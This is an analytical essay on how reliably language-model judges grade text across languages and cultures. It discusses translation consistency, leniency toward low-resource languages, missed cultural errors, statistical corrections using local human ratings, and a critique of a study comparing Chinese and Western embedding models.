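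Even GPT-6.1 was slightly less accurate in some languages, scoring 97.3% in English and 93.1% in Yoruba. Jev's accuracy fell from 93.6% in English to 74.9% in Yoruba. A shortage of training text doesn't always cause such a large drop, since Jev scored 92.9% in Albanian, which the dataset also classes as low-resource.

### Consistent about facts, unsure about quality

In the table, GPT-6.1 was by far the most consistent judge across languages, but it matched people's preferences slightly less often than the other two.

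An exam question has the same answer in every language, so a judge that has the correct answer and can read the languages will give the same verdict in each one. Consistency on exam questions therefore mostly tests knowledge and comprehension. Having the correct answer doesn't help a judge decide which of two replies sounds more natural to a Korean reader.

In the quality ratings, GPT-6.1's weakness isn't confined to rare languages. It picked the better answer 69.6% of the time in American English, 60.3% in German and 55.7% in Swedish, but 75.2% in Swahili and 82.4% in Korean. With about 110 pairs per variety on average, gaps of ten points or so could be chance. The answers in each variety are also different texts, so the ratings can't show whether GPT-6.1 judges quality consistently across languages.

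Disagreement among the raters doesn't explain the low scores either. Their agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.84, far higher than that of general readers on literary passages. Whitehouse and colleagues trained and screened their raters and gave them detailed criteria, which probably made them agree more than ordinary speakers of the language would.

An older set of ratings, from *METAL* (Hada, Gumma and colleagues, 2024), shows a similar pattern. Native speakers of ten languages rated 1,000 summaries by GPT-4, which had been told to write about half of them badly. GPT-4's ratings of its own summaries were closer to the human ratings than those of GPT-3.5 or Google's PaLM 2. Its worst result was in judging whether Bengali wording would sound natural to a native speaker, with an F1 score of 0.22, compared with 0.81 between the human raters. But it also did badly in Japanese (0.47 against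 0.95), which is not a low-resource language, and well in Swahili (0.76 against 0.82).

When Liu and colleagues repeated the test with newer judges, GPT-6.1's ratings had a rank correlation of 0.63 with the human ratings, twice as high as on the chatbot answers. The deliberately bad summaries probably made agreement easier. Bengali was still the weakest language, with an F1 of 0.33 against 0.65 in English. This version of F1 gives rare ratings as much weight as common ones.

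### How many verdicts would have changed anyway?

A judge may change its verdict between English and Chinese simply because it is unstable. In *Does the Judge Prefer English?*, Yin (2026) collected the data to check this, using all 419 answer pairs in LLMBar, each of which has one clearly better answer. GPT-4.1 mini translated each pair into Chinese and also produced a version that mixes Chinese and English. Four judges, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, then compared the answers in every version and in both orders.

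Moving from English to Chinese or mixed text changed 10.7% to 14.4% of the verdicts, depending on the judge and the version. The move to Chinese changed 12.7% on average, about as many as swapping the order of the two answers in English (12.1%), which should not affect the verdict. Yin could have sharpened the comparison by also rewording the English texts, to show how many verdicts change with any new wording.

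All four judges were less accurate in Chinese than in English, by 2.7 to 6.0 percentage points, so instability alone doesn't explain the differences between languages. They were also more sensitive to presentation order, which changed 14.9% of verdicts in Chinese and 18.1% in mixed text.

The translations might have caused the loss of accuracy. Yin told the translating model to preserve every mistake, but if it corrected one in the worse answer, the two answers could become equally good. A judge that recognised this would then be marked wrong for a correct verdict. An automatic check for missing text, severe shortening and changed numbers flagged 19 of the 419 items. Without them, the share of changed verdicts was still between 9.1% and 13.8%. No bilingual reader checked whether the remaining items kept their meaning.

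To test whether judges favour English, Yin had four judge models compare a good English answer with its Chinese translation. They called a tie in 82% to 98% of cases. When they did choose, all four chose the Chinese version more often, most clearly Claude Haiku 4.5, which picked the Chinese version in 15.0% of cases and the English one in 2.6%. A judge can therefore be less accurate in Chinese without favouring English.

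### Spoiling a good answer

Another way to know the right verdict in advance is to damage a good answer, since the judge should always prefer the original. In *BabelJudge*, KC (2026) did this automatically by cutting off the last sentences, shuffling the sentences, changing numbers, removing names, or padding the text with repetition. This method needs no translators or human raters, so it is cheap to run in any language with a collection of good answers.

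KC tested a small version of Qwen 2.5 in four languages. The reliability score in the table combines accuracy with consistency when the order changes, and subtracts for position bias:

R = (0.6 × accuracy + 0.4 × consistency) × (1 − 0.8 × position bias).

The full formula also has a penalty for preferring padded answers, but it doesn't affect any of these results. For Swahili, the calculation is (0.6 × 0.66 + 0.4 × 0.48) × (1 − 0.8 × 0.08), or 0.55.

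| Language | Picks the original | Same verdict in both orders | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 83.5% | 67% | 0.714 |
| English | 81.5% | 63% | 0.700 |
| Arabic | 77.0% | 64% | 0.695 |
| Swahili | 66.0% | 48% | 0.550 |

Reliability is 16 points lower in Swahili than in Hindi, a fall of 23%, and accuracy is 17.5 points lower. KC describes the reliability gap as 23 points and argues that accuracy understates it, but the accuracy gap is slightly larger and would have been enough on its own to identify Swahili as the problem.

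The difference between languages may not be entirely due to the language. Each language had its own set of only ten source answers, so the Swahili ones may have been harder to judge. The edits may also do different amounts of damage in each language, since one edit removes names by deleting capitalised words, and Hindi and Arabic have no capital letters. The test shows that a small judge can miss crude damage in Swahili, but it provides little evidence about larger judges or subtler differences in quality.

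### Higher scores for rarer languages

The measures so far have mostly counted changed verdicts. A judge can also rank texts in the same order in every language but give higher scores in some languages than in others.

In *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026) gave judges the same answers in 23 languages, using professional translations, according to the paper. Four prompted judges scored each answer from 1 to 5, and four reward models scored it on their own scales. The prompted judges' average scores differed by 0.4 to 0.5 points between the highest-scoring languages, such as Hindi and Hebrew, and the lowest, such as Italian and French. The reward models tended to give higher scores to languages with less text on the web (a rank correlation of −0.81). This tendency was weaker among the prompted judges.

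Poor translation is an unlikely cause, because it would normally lower the scores for rarer languages. The pattern also appeared in two newer judges. GPT-4.1 mini's average scores differed by about 0.6 points between languages, and Qwen3-32B's by up to 1.28. Zhou and colleagues didn't test any of the leading models of late 2026.

The extra half point matters when a system accepts everything above a fixed score. One reward model picked the better of two safety-related answers almost as often in Ukrainian (87%) as in English (93%). But with the same cut-off for both languages, it accepted 67% of the Ukrainian answers and 23% of the English ones. A writing competition that used such a judge for shortlisting would favour entries in the languages the judge scores generously.

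Zhou and colleagues suspected that judges give higher scores when they are unsure. They measured how improbable each answer was under the judge's underlying model, and found that languages with less probable text got higher scores. Uncertainty can't be the whole explanation, because language still predicted the scores after the researchers accounted for this measure. Within a single language, less probable chatbot answers also tended to get lower scores, though the measure is summed over the whole text and so partly reflects length.

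Other evidence on leniency is mixed. In Liu and colleagues' test of exam answers, Jev's typical mistake in low-resource languages was to accept a wrong answer that it had rejected in English, while Qwen3.8-27B's was to reject a right answer that it had accepted in English. A team using a new judge therefore can't assume that it will be lenient in low-resource languages.

### Languages without a human check

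Leniency and inconsistency are easier to correct when someone has compared the judge's ratings with those of people who speak the language. In *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Doğruöz and colleagues surveyed 33 papers on multilingual or low-resource settings. The researchers compared the judge with human ratings or known correct answers in 23 of them, checked only its consistency in two, and did not check it at all in eight.

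The 23 include papers that checked only some of their languages. Three of the eight papers without a check used judges on low-resource languages. In one, researchers relied on GPT-4o alone to grade Nepali text, citing earlier work on how many languages the model covers. In another, the team treated the judge's preferences as the correct answers across 18 languages, including Yoruba and Telugu.

Validation is fairly common overall, but researchers often skip it for the languages where judges are most likely to fail. No paper in the survey covered an Indigenous American or Pacific Island language, and the only languages from sub-Saharan Africa were Maasai, Swahili and Yoruba.

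### Cheap corrections

If a judge consistently scores one language higher than another, the simplest remedy is to subtract the difference. Suppose it gives the Hindi versions of a set of texts an average of 4.2 and the English versions 3.8. Taking 0.4 off every Hindi score makes the averages equal. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, a correction of this kind reduced the gap in acceptance rates between languages by 60.9% on average. It can't correct for a wider spread of scores in one language, or for misreadings of particular texts. It also doesn't show which language's scores, if any, were right.

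Fu and Liu recommend a majority vote among several open models. Across five tasks and two kinds of verdict, the vote was more consistent than the worst of its three members in eight of ten cases, but than the best in only two. A vote helps a user who doesn't know which judge is best avoid relying on the worst one, though testing the judges first and choosing the best would usually work better. Asking for a short explanation with the grade raised GPT-4o's kappa on the reading questions from 0.25 to 0.32, and had a smaller effect on translations.

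Translating the judge's instructions seems to be unnecessary. Liu and colleagues compared English instructions with instructions in the language of the text, and Jev's accuracy changed by less than half a percentage point on both exam answers and preferences. When they kept only the verdicts where Jev's confidence was at least 95%, its agreement with people's preferences rose from 74.6% to 86.7%, but 62% of the pairs were left without a verdict.

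### Training a judge on ratings from 47 language varieties

A more expensive remedy is to train the judge on ratings by native speakers. Whitehouse and colleagues did this with reinforcement learning on about 4,700 pairs of answers. The judge scored both answers in a pair and earned a point for each score that matched the human one, half a point for each that was off by one, and another point for putting the two answers in the right order. If people scored a pair 4 and 2 and the judge scored it 4 and 3, the judge would earn 1 + 0.5 + 1 = 2.5 points.

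Training raised Llama 4 Scout's agreement with people from 56.3% of pairs to 62.6%. The best untrained judge, GPT-4.1, reached 59.2%. These figures aren't comparable with the 72.0% for GPT-6.1 on the same dataset, because Whitehouse and colleagues counted ties as a third possible outcome and Liu and colleagues left tied pairs out.

A smaller model, Qwen3-4B, gained 2.9 points on average, but the published results vary widely by language. Agreement rose by 18.0 points in Romanian and 16.2 in Gujarati, but fell by 15.4 in European Spanish. In Mexican Spanish it rose by 2.6 points (the paper labels this variety "en_MX", apparently a slip for "es_MX"). The test set has only about 38 pairs per variety, so a fall of 15.4 points is a net loss of about six pairs. Among 47 varieties, a few swings of this size are likely even if training helps every language equally.

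Training on the English ratings alone made the judge worse than the baseline across the 47 varieties. This may be partly because only four of them are English, so the judge had far fewer examples to learn from. Training also did little to help the judge with local facts, such as what people prepare for a particular holiday, which a judge can't learn from a few thousand ratings.

The researchers then used their trained Qwen judge to train a chatbot. Across ten languages, human raters preferred the new chatbot's answers 55.7% of the time and the old one's 35.2%. But the trained Llama judge's scores rose by 0.86 points on the five-point scale, more than twice the 0.36-point rise in human scores, so a developer who relied on that judge would overestimate the improvement.

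### Carrying English judgements into other languages

Most languages have no set of ratings to train on, so several teams have tried to transfer what a judge learns in English to other languages. This works well for checking answers against a known solution. After training only on English, the small judge in *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) judged 97.2% of Arabic answers correctly, and further training in several languages raised this only to 97.8%. *LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model* (2024) found that a model's skill at judging English predicted its skill at judging Korean better than its scores on Korean knowledge tests did, although the judges often missed cultural errors. For open judges, *M-Prometheus* (2025) favours training on text written in many languages from the start. But M-Prometheus was one of the four prompted judges whose scores varied with language in Zhou and colleagues' study, so such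 training doesn't guarantee equal scores.

Sheth, Jonke and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition*, split the task into specific questions, such as whether a summary adds anything that isn't in the source. A model writes the questions in English, and the judge answers each with a score from 1 to 10, whatever the language of the text. A small neural network, trained only on English examples with human verdicts, learns to combine the scores into a yes or no. The idea is that "adds nothing new" means the same in Thai as in English, so the combination should work in both.

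The researchers tested this by having a large Qwen model judge whether summaries of BBC news articles were faithful to the articles. The table shows accuracy with faithful and unfaithful summaries given equal weight, so guessing would score 50%. The middle column shows the best result in each language from six other methods, one of which is the simple prompt.

| Language | Simple prompt | Best other method | Shared criteria, trained on English |
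|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 77.9% | 79.5% | 85.5% |
| French | 74.3% | 76.6% | 82.4% |
| Swahili | 73.0% | 77.7% | 79.0% |
| Thai | 72.6% | 75.1% | 75.1% |
| Arabic | 69.7% | 73.4% | 74.6% |
| Hindi | 68.0% | 69.4% | 70.0% |
| Burmese | 70.2% | 70.2% | 67.7% |
| Amharic | 54.7% | 61.2% | 64.7% |

The method improved on the simple prompt in every language except Burmese. The largest gain was in Amharic, at 10 points, followed by French and Spanish. But even with shared criteria, the judge was still much less accurate in Amharic than in Spanish.

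Some of the gain may come from the network's training on labelled examples from the same dataset, rather than from shared criteria. The other methods in the table had no such training. The network could have learned, for instance, how strict the human raters were. Sheth and colleagues could test this by training a network the same way on the judge's single overall score.

Judgements of faithfulness may well transfer between languages too, because the judge can compare the summary with the article. Criteria for good writing, such as how soon the main point comes, may transfer less easily, because a network trained only on English ratings would give them the same weight in every language as in English.

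## Judges checked against readers from the culture concerned

Translating a text shows whether a judge gives it the same grade in two languages, but not whether readers from either culture would agree with the grade. A story set in Dhaka can have perfect grammar and no factual mistakes and still seem wrong to someone who lives there. To test whether judges notice this, researchers need readers from the culture the text describes.

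### What local readers notice

A team from the South Korean university KAIST, Google and Universitas Gadjah Mada in Indonesia built such a test, *JuICE* (2026), for the United States, South Korea, Indonesia and Bangladesh. Three language models wrote 1,050 responses to everyday requests for stories, ideas and practical advice. The responses were in English and, outside the United States, also in each country's main language. Another model then corrected the grammar so that simple mistakes wouldn't dominate.

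Two of the 44 native annotators read each response and marked phrases that were culturally or linguistically wrong. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 did the same. The annotators then checked each other's marks and the models', and an error counted only if everyone who checked it agreed. This left 7,470 errors.

The researchers distinguish thin errors, which are on the surface, from thick errors, which take some knowledge of a culture to recognise. Thin errors are language mistakes and wrong facts. For example, one response mentions environmental science at Universitas Gadjah Mada, and anyone could look up that the university has no bachelor's degree in that subject.

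Thick errors are harder to look up. One story set in Bangladesh puts its character in a coffee shop, where a local reader would expect a roadside tea stall. Bangladesh does have coffee shops, so the detail is not false. An Indonesian story makes an error of connotation when it calls the scent of jasmine "typically a harbinger of peace", because Indonesian readers associate it with funerals and spirits. Errors of specificity draw a category too widely or too narrowly. One response equates religious activities in Indonesia with Islamic study, although the country officially recognises six religions. Stories can also leave out context, as when one describes a football fan holding a soda in a Seoul sports bar during a big match without mentioning the usual beer and fried chicken.

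### What the judges missed

Ten judges then looked for the errors on the list. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, with an F1 of 0.51. It found 55% of the errors, and 46% of the phrases it marked were on the list. Gemini 3 Flash found 48% of the errors that local human annotators had noticed, and no judge found more.

The six best judges found 38% to 69% of the factual errors about a culture, but only 19% to 31% of the cases of missing context. They did just as badly on missing context when they only had to say whether a sentence contained an error, so the lack of an obvious phrase to mark when something is absent may not explain the difference.

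Web search helps a judge check facts in the news but was little use here. When the researchers had a model extract cultural claims from the responses and check them with Google, the method had an F1 of only 0.12. One response, for example, describes the Korean concept of *han* as a collective feeling of grief, which a search confirms. But the response uses the word as if it referred specifically to mourning the dead, and to Korean readers it means something much broader.

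The highest F1 was 0.34 for the American responses and 0.62 for the Bengali ones. The judges probably did better on the Bengali responses because these contained more ordinary language mistakes, which are easier to find, and more than twice as many errors in total. It is unlikely that the judges understood Bangladesh better than the United States.

### Which way the labels tilt

Models helped compile the list of errors used to test the judges. In the first round, Gemini 3 Pro marked an average of 4.9 errors per response and GPT-5.1 marked 3.3, while the human annotators marked 2.3. A large share of the list is therefore errors that a model can notice, which favours the judges. It probably most favours newer models from the same two companies, which took the top three places. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 55% of all errors but only 46% of those that people had found.

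Thick errors made up 46.5% of the errors the human annotators found, compared with 39.1% for Gemini and 24.0% for GPT-5.1, so adding the models' findings lowered the share of thick errors in the list. Dropping every disputed error probably lowered it too, because people are more likely to disagree about a connotation than about a spelling mistake.

The scoring may also understate the judges' accuracy, because when a judge marks a real error that isn't on the list, the mark counts as wrong. This also affects the scores based on human-found errors alone, where the highest F1 is 0.26, because correctly marking an error that only a model had found then counts as wrong. The share of human-found errors that a judge misses doesn't have this problem, so it is the better figure to remember.

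The human annotators were also a skewed group. Eight of the ten Koreans were under 25, and 13 of the 14 Bangladeshis were men. Older or rural readers might have objected to different things.

### Explaining the errors to the judge

A judge may miss thick errors because nobody told it to look for them. To check this, JuICE gave Gemma 4 31B, the best open model in the test, definitions of every type of error, with examples. The share of errors it found rose from 34.0% to 38.5%, but the share of its marks that were right fell from 59.8% to 52.1%. F1 rose only from 0.431 to 0.441, less than the usual variation between runs.

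Two Gemini models also found more errors with this kind of help, particularly thick cultural errors, where the share they found rose by 10 to 12 percentage points. But they also raised more false alarms, and their F1 fell slightly. The help is therefore much more useful when a local editor checks each mark than when the judge works alone, because the editor can dismiss a false alarm but won't see an error the judge missed.

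### Scores for stories about five African communities

A judge that misses many errors could still rank whole stories much as local readers do. Ochieng, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Toward Cultural Alignment* with 199 AI-made picture stories about living with diabetes. Each story had four paragraphs, each with an image, and was about a member of one of five communities: the Luo or Kikuyu of Kenya, the Hausa of northern Nigeria, the AmaXhosa of South Africa's Eastern Cape, or the Xichangana community around Maputo in Mozambique. The Xichangana stories were in Portuguese and the rest in English.

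Nineteen people scored the stories about their own community from 0 to 100 for how well they fitted its culture. Five model judges, including GPT-5.5 and Kimi-K2.6, used the same scale. The agreement column below shows how closely individual raters' scores matched, where 1 is perfect agreement. The ranges cover the five model judges.

| Community | Raters | Agreement between raters | Judges' correlation with raters | Raters' average score | Judges' average minus raters' |
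|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luo | 6 | 0.63 | 0.82 to 0.89 | 65.6 | −6 to +6 |
| Hausa | 3 | 0.81 | 0.67 to 0.80 | 57.4 | +1 to +7 |
| Kikuyu | 4 | 0.60 | 0.50 to 0.64 | 76.2 | −16 to −2 |
| Xichangana | 4 | 0.33 | 0.39 to 0.51 | 24.5 | +36 to +45 |
| AmaXhosa | 2 | 0.63 | 0.26 to 0.40 | 62.8 | −1 to +15 |

The judges ranked the Luo stories almost as the raters did, but their rankings of the AmaXhosa stories were only loosely related to the raters'. Disagreement between the two AmaXhosa raters can't explain this, because they agreed with each other about as well as the Luo raters did. A perfect judge could still have reached a correlation of nearly 0.9 with their average. But both raters were women in their late twenties, and they may share tastes that the rest of their community doesn't. With 40 stories, the AmaXhosa correlation of 0.33 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about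 0 to 0.6. The AmaXhosa result is therefore clearly worse than the Luo one, but not clearly worse than the Kikuyu one.

### The same average everywhere

GPT-5.5's average score was between 60 and 63 for all five communities, while the raters' averages ranged from 24.5 to 76.2. Ochieng and colleagues don't mention this pattern, which appears when the judge's difference from the raters is added to the raters' average. GPT-5.5 could partly tell better stories from worse ones within a community, but its averages did not indicate that one community's stories were worse overall than another's.

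One Xichangana rater pointed out that nobody in their culture would wear a hat to a medical consultation, because it is disrespectful. Another complained that the Portuguese was typically Brazilian. The language-model judges gave these stories about 60 to 70 points.

The raters may also have used the scale differently. Of the phrases they picked out, Xichangana raters marked 72% as connected to their culture, not far below the AmaXhosa raters' 79%, yet their average score was 38 points lower. No one rated another community's stories, so we can't tell whether the Xichangana raters were stricter or had worse stories to rate. They also gave nearly every story a low score, which left little ranking for the judges to match.

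*Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (Uzor, Lemofouet and colleagues, 2026) compared judges' ratings of short answers about the customs of the Igbo, a people of southern Nigeria, with a native speaker's ratings. The judges agreed with the native speaker on the quality of the language, but not on whether the answers were true to the culture. The comparison depends on one person's standards.

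The language of a story may affect the raters as well as the judge. In *LLMs as Cultural Archives* (2026), GPT-4o's scores for stories in Indonesian, Chinese and Arabic correlated with local raters' scores at 0.7 to 0.9. The correlations for English stories were much less stable, and the one for the fluency of stories about Egypt was −0.6. The raters also agreed less with each other on the English stories, so the instability may not be due to the judge. All the stories in the African study were in English or Portuguese, and the judges might have performed differently on stories in Luo or isiXhosa.

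Ochieng and colleagues also had people and judges mark the phrases that carried cultural meaning. Pairs of people from the same community matched each other with an average F1 of only 0.42. The 0.51 from JuICE is not directly comparable, because the tasks differ and JuICE counts fairly small overlaps as matches, but people probably could not reach a perfect score of 1 either.

### The same Persian texts, two conclusions

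Two studies of Persian used the same 200 short literary texts, most of them a single sentence, and reached different conclusions about judges. People wrote half of the texts and GPT-3.5 wrote the other half. One text compares the memory of a loved one to a flag of peace amid a riot of thoughts.

In the earlier study, *Evaluating the Creativity of LLMs in Persian Literary Text Generation*, Tourajmehr, Modarres and Yaghoobzadeh (2025) reported strong agreement between people and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, ranging from 0.39 to 0.69 across four qualities, where 1 is perfect. GPT-4o agreed with people about as closely on most of the qualities, but its agreement on the fluency of the human texts was −0.26. It also tended to score AI texts higher than human ones.

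In *CLIN*, Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026) tested seven judges, again including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and found limited agreement. The average rank correlation was 0.40 for originality, about 0.14 for emotion and 0.07 for attractiveness.

The texts were the same, so the difference comes mainly from the raters and the questions they answered. In the 2025 study, two raters, who apparently also wrote the paper, met to align their standards and then answered three questions about each quality on a five-point scale. In the 2026 study, five graduate students had one calibration session and gave each quality a single rating from 1 to 3. Averaging three answers removes some of the noise, and people who have discussed their standards at length tend to agree more. The studies also used different measures of agreement, and "fluency" meant natural, grammatical Persian in the first but the number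 of ideas in the second, so a judge could do well in one study and badly in the other.

The five students' ratings were noisy. The reliability of their average was between 0.40 and 0.56, so even a perfect judge could reach a correlation of only about 0.6 to 0.75. The correlation of 0.40 for originality should be compared with that limit rather than with 1. Noise doesn't explain why the correlation for attractiveness was only 0.07, because the students' ratings were equally reliable on both qualities. The judges appear to have picked up part of what these readers found original but almost nothing of what they found appealing.

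Modarres and colleagues tried giving the judges rated examples, combining three judges by majority vote, and having judges debate their scores, but none of these consistently improved agreement. Rewording the question mattered more, as Claude's fluency scores under two wordings correlated at only 0.33. A count of the different words in a text, excluding common ones like "the", correlated at 0.67 with human ratings of elaboration, meaning the amount of detail in the text. On the human-written texts, the count did significantly better than Claude.

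Judges did better with longer Persian texts. *Constrained Semantic Decompression in LLMs through Persian Proverb-Conditioned Story Generation* (Habibzadeh, Khoshtab and colleagues, 2026) compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with three graduate students on 80 children's stories based on proverbs. Gemini's agreement with the students was 0.74 on whether the story conveyed the proverb's meaning and 0.55 on creativity, while the students' agreement with each other was 0.88 and 0.83. A proverb's meaning is a more definite thing to check than the attractiveness of a sentence.

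Habibzadeh and colleagues give more prominence to a higher figure, 0.87 for conveying the meaning, calculated by counting the judge as a fourth member of the panel. But when the three people agree closely, the panel's figure stays high almost regardless of the fourth member's scores. Even a judge that scored at random would produce about 0.69.

### Correcting a judge with a few local ratings

A judge that is too generous can still be useful if someone measures how generous it is. A local panel rates a small random sample of the texts, the researcher compares its scores with the judge's, and then subtracts the average difference from the judge's overall mean:

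corrected mean = judge's mean on all texts − (judge's mean on the sample − people's mean on the sample).

Suppose a judge scores thousands of stories from two communities on a five-point scale.

| | Judge, all stories | Judge, sample | People, sample | Corrected mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Community A | 4.2 | 4.1 | 3.5 | 3.6 |
| Community B | 4.0 | 3.9 | 4.1 | 4.2 |

On the sample, the judge scores A 0.6 points too high, so A's corrected mean is 4.2 − 0.6 = 3.6. It scores B 0.2 points too low, so B's corrected mean is 4.0 + 0.2 = 4.2. The correction reverses the judge's ranking and puts B ahead of A.

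Statisticians call this method prediction-powered inference. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) proves that, for yes-or-no verdicts, the corrected mean is right on average for any sample size. Local ratings show which languages' averages are right, whereas an earlier remedy for judges that are lenient in some languages only made the averages equal.

The correction depends on several assumptions:

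- The sample must resemble the rest of the texts. If the panel rates only short stories, the correction may be wrong for long ones.
- The raters must represent the readers who matter. Two women in their late twenties can't stand in for all AmaXhosa readers, and where American and Chinese panels disagree, each needs its own correction.
- The judge model and the prompt must stay the same, since a reworded question can change the scores.
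- When comparing communities, a 4 must mean the same to both panels. If A's raters are simply stricter, as the Xichangana raters may have been, the reversal in the table says nothing about the stories.

Pooling the two samples to save money can put the wrong community ahead. In the example, the average difference across both samples is 0.2 points, and subtracting it from each mean gives 4.0 for A and 3.8 for B, when B should be ahead. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns of a similar problem when researchers share one set of human ratings between several models they want to compare.

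### How many ratings are enough

The corrected mean is right on average, but it can be well off when people have rated only a few stories. Suppose the gap between the judge's score and the panel's has a standard deviation of 1 point across stories. With 25 rated stories per community, each corrected mean has a margin of error of about 0.4 points. B's lead of 0.6 then has a margin of nearly 0.6, so it is only just distinguishable from zero. With 15 rated stories per community, the margin on the lead is about 0.75, and A could still be ahead. With 100, it falls below 0.3. Running the judge on more stories would hardly help, because this part of the uncertainty shrinks only when people rate more stories.

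A researcher could also ignore the judge and average the human ratings. Whether the judge adds anything depends on how closely its scores follow people's. With a method that gives a poor judge less weight, and a very large number of judged texts, m human ratings are worth about

m / (1 − r²)

ratings without a judge, where r is the correlation between the judge's scores and people's. At 0.85, as with the Luo stories, 25 ratings do the work of about 90. At 0.33, as with one judge on the AmaXhosa stories, they do the work of 28. The simple correction in the example gives the judge full weight, and below a correlation of about 0.5 it would do worse than using the human ratings alone.

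*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) suggests that a judge is worth using when r² is at least 0.4 and too poor to use when it is below 0.2. By this rule, all five judges in the African study are worth using for Luo and Hausa stories, only one is worth using for Kikuyu stories, and all five are too poor to use for AmaXhosa stories. Arawjo's software needs at least 15 human ratings to calculate anything.

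A judge's scores need correcting even when the judge agrees well with people. Researchers often report good agreement and then run statistical tests on the raw scores. In Arawjo's simulations, this produced false findings, and for many measures of agreement the risk was highest when agreement was almost perfect. This is probably because even a small, steady bias looks statistically significant when a judge has little random error.

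The correction applies to averages and does not fix the grades of individual stories. Subtracting 0.6 points from every story from a community leaves their order unchanged, so if the judge had ranked the coffee-shop story above one set at a tea stall, it would still rank higher.

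## Judges built in China and in the West compared

A Chinese newspaper that wants a judge with its readers' tastes has reason to prefer one built in China over one built in the United States only if a model's origin affects its grades. Yavuz, Kabir and Özkan (2025), in *Geopolitical Parallax*, conclude that it does for news, but some of their main figures compare different articles, and the models in the study never give a verdict. Lee, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Jury Duty*, asked American and Chinese models for verdicts, but on pictures rather than text. They found only a small effect of origin, which may just mean that the Chinese models give slightly higher scores.

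### From an article to a probability

Yavuz and colleagues used embedding models, which turn each text into a long list of numbers so that texts with similar content get similar lists. Search engines use these models to match documents to queries. An embedding model doesn't write text, so researchers can't prompt it to score a text against a rubric. The researchers class 12 of their models as Chinese (three versions of Qwen3, seven of BGE and two of Jina) and ten as Western (six from Snowflake and four from IBM).

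To get something like a grade, the researchers trained classifiers on top of each model:

1. Each model turned the rated articles in the News Quality Dataset into embeddings.
2. For each model and each rated aspect, including overall quality, the researchers fitted a logistic regression. This multiplies each number in the embedding by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability, in this case the probability that people rated the article above 2 out of 5.
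3. Zephyr-7B, a small language model, wrote 4,664 short made-up news texts: 1,929 about Palestine, 1,378 about the United States and 1,357 about China. Some are deliberately hostile, such as one that calls American leaders "corrupt puppets" of wealthy elites.
4. The researchers ran the classifiers on these texts and averaged the probabilities within each group of models.

The paper's main measure is the Chinese average minus the Western average:

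Δ = p̄(Chinese models) − p̄(Western models).

Δ is the Chinese group's average score minus the Western group's. On the Palestine texts, the largest gap was in subjectivity, which the Chinese group scored lower (Δ = −0.109). The Chinese group also gave lower scores for positive emotion (−0.064), attractiveness (−0.052), popularity (−0.050) and fluency (−0.046), and higher scores for novelty (+0.041) and descriptiveness (+0.028).

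Yavuz and colleagues compared the Chinese models' scores for texts about the United States with the Western models' scores for texts about China. The Chinese models' scores were lower for technicality (by 0.102), conciseness (0.096), overall quality (0.090) and fluency (0.085), and higher for negative emotion (by 0.041). They interpret this as a sign that each group of models assesses the other country's coverage differently, with the Chinese models harsher on the United States.

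### Every classifier learned from the same ratings

The Chinese and Western classifiers in this study learned from the same human ratings of Yahoo News articles, so they share a standard of good journalism. A model's origin can affect the result only through how its embeddings represent a text.

The Chinese and Western models predicted people's ratings of the articles about equally well. Averaged across the published results, the F1 for subjectivity was 0.77 for the Chinese models and 0.76 for the Western ones, and the F1 for overall quality was 0.72 and 0.70, respectively. The differences within each group were much larger. Among the Chinese models alone, the F1 for quality ranged from 0.64 to 0.77.

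The made-up texts are a different kind of writing from the Yahoo articles, so the classifiers had to extrapolate. Two classifiers that agree on familiar articles can disagree on unfamiliar ones for reasons unrelated to any country. One possible reason is a default software setting that keeps each classifier's weights small to avoid fitting noise. If a model's embeddings lie close together, small weights can't separate them well, and the probabilities stay near 0.5. Two models could therefore put the texts in the same order and still produce different averages.

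No human rated the made-up texts, so the study also can't show which group of models was closer to human opinion. The Western models may have been right to give the Palestine texts a higher probability of being subjective.

### The cross-topic figures compare different articles

The −0.090 for quality is the Chinese models' average for one set of texts minus the Western models' average for another. Writing C for the Chinese models' average and W for the Western models', it splits into two parts:

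C(US) − W(China) = [C(US) − W(US)] + [W(US) − W(China)].

The part in the first brackets is the difference between the models on the same American texts, which is what a study of model origin should measure. The rest is the difference between American and Chinese texts as judged by the Western models alone. The paper reports only the total.

An invented example shows how misleading the total can be:

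| | Texts about the US | Texts about China |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese models | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| Western models | 0.60 | 0.69 |

Here the two groups agree completely, but the paper's method gives 0.60 − 0.69, or −0.09. This could happen if Zephyr wrote better texts about China. It used the same prompts with the country's name swapped, but wrote new text each time. In the published samples, the text about America is a general rant about politicians, while the one about China refers to a specific event, the protests in Hong Kong.

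The Palestine texts, which both groups scored for fluency, allow a rough check. The Chinese models' average on them was 0.046 lower. If these models give lower fluency scores to any text of this kind, that would explain more than half of the 0.085 gap without any effect specific to the United States.

To test for national favouritism, the researchers would need all four averages in the table. They could then ask whether the Chinese models' scores fall more than the Western models' scores between the texts about China and those about the United States:

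[C(US) − C(China)] − [W(US) − W(China)].

In the example this is −0.09 − (−0.09), or 0. The models and texts were already available, so computing the missing averages would have taken little extra work.

### Some of the models are in the wrong group

Two of the 12 models classed as Chinese come from Jina AI. *Jina Embeddings* (Günther, Milliken and colleagues, 2023), the paper that presented them, lists a company address in Berlin. The team built the models on Google's T5 and removed non-English text from the training data. Jina AI's website lists offices in Berlin and Sunnyvale, California, but none in China. The search company Elastic bought Jina AI in October 2025.

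Snowflake's large version 2.0, one of the "Western" models, started from bge-m3-retromae, an early stage of BGE-M3 (Yu, Merrick and colleagues, 2024, *Arctic-Embed 2.0*). Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2024, *M3-Embedding*) developed BGE-M3 at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and the University of Science and Technology of China. The study puts BGE-M3 in its Chinese group, so two closely related models are on opposite sides of the comparison.

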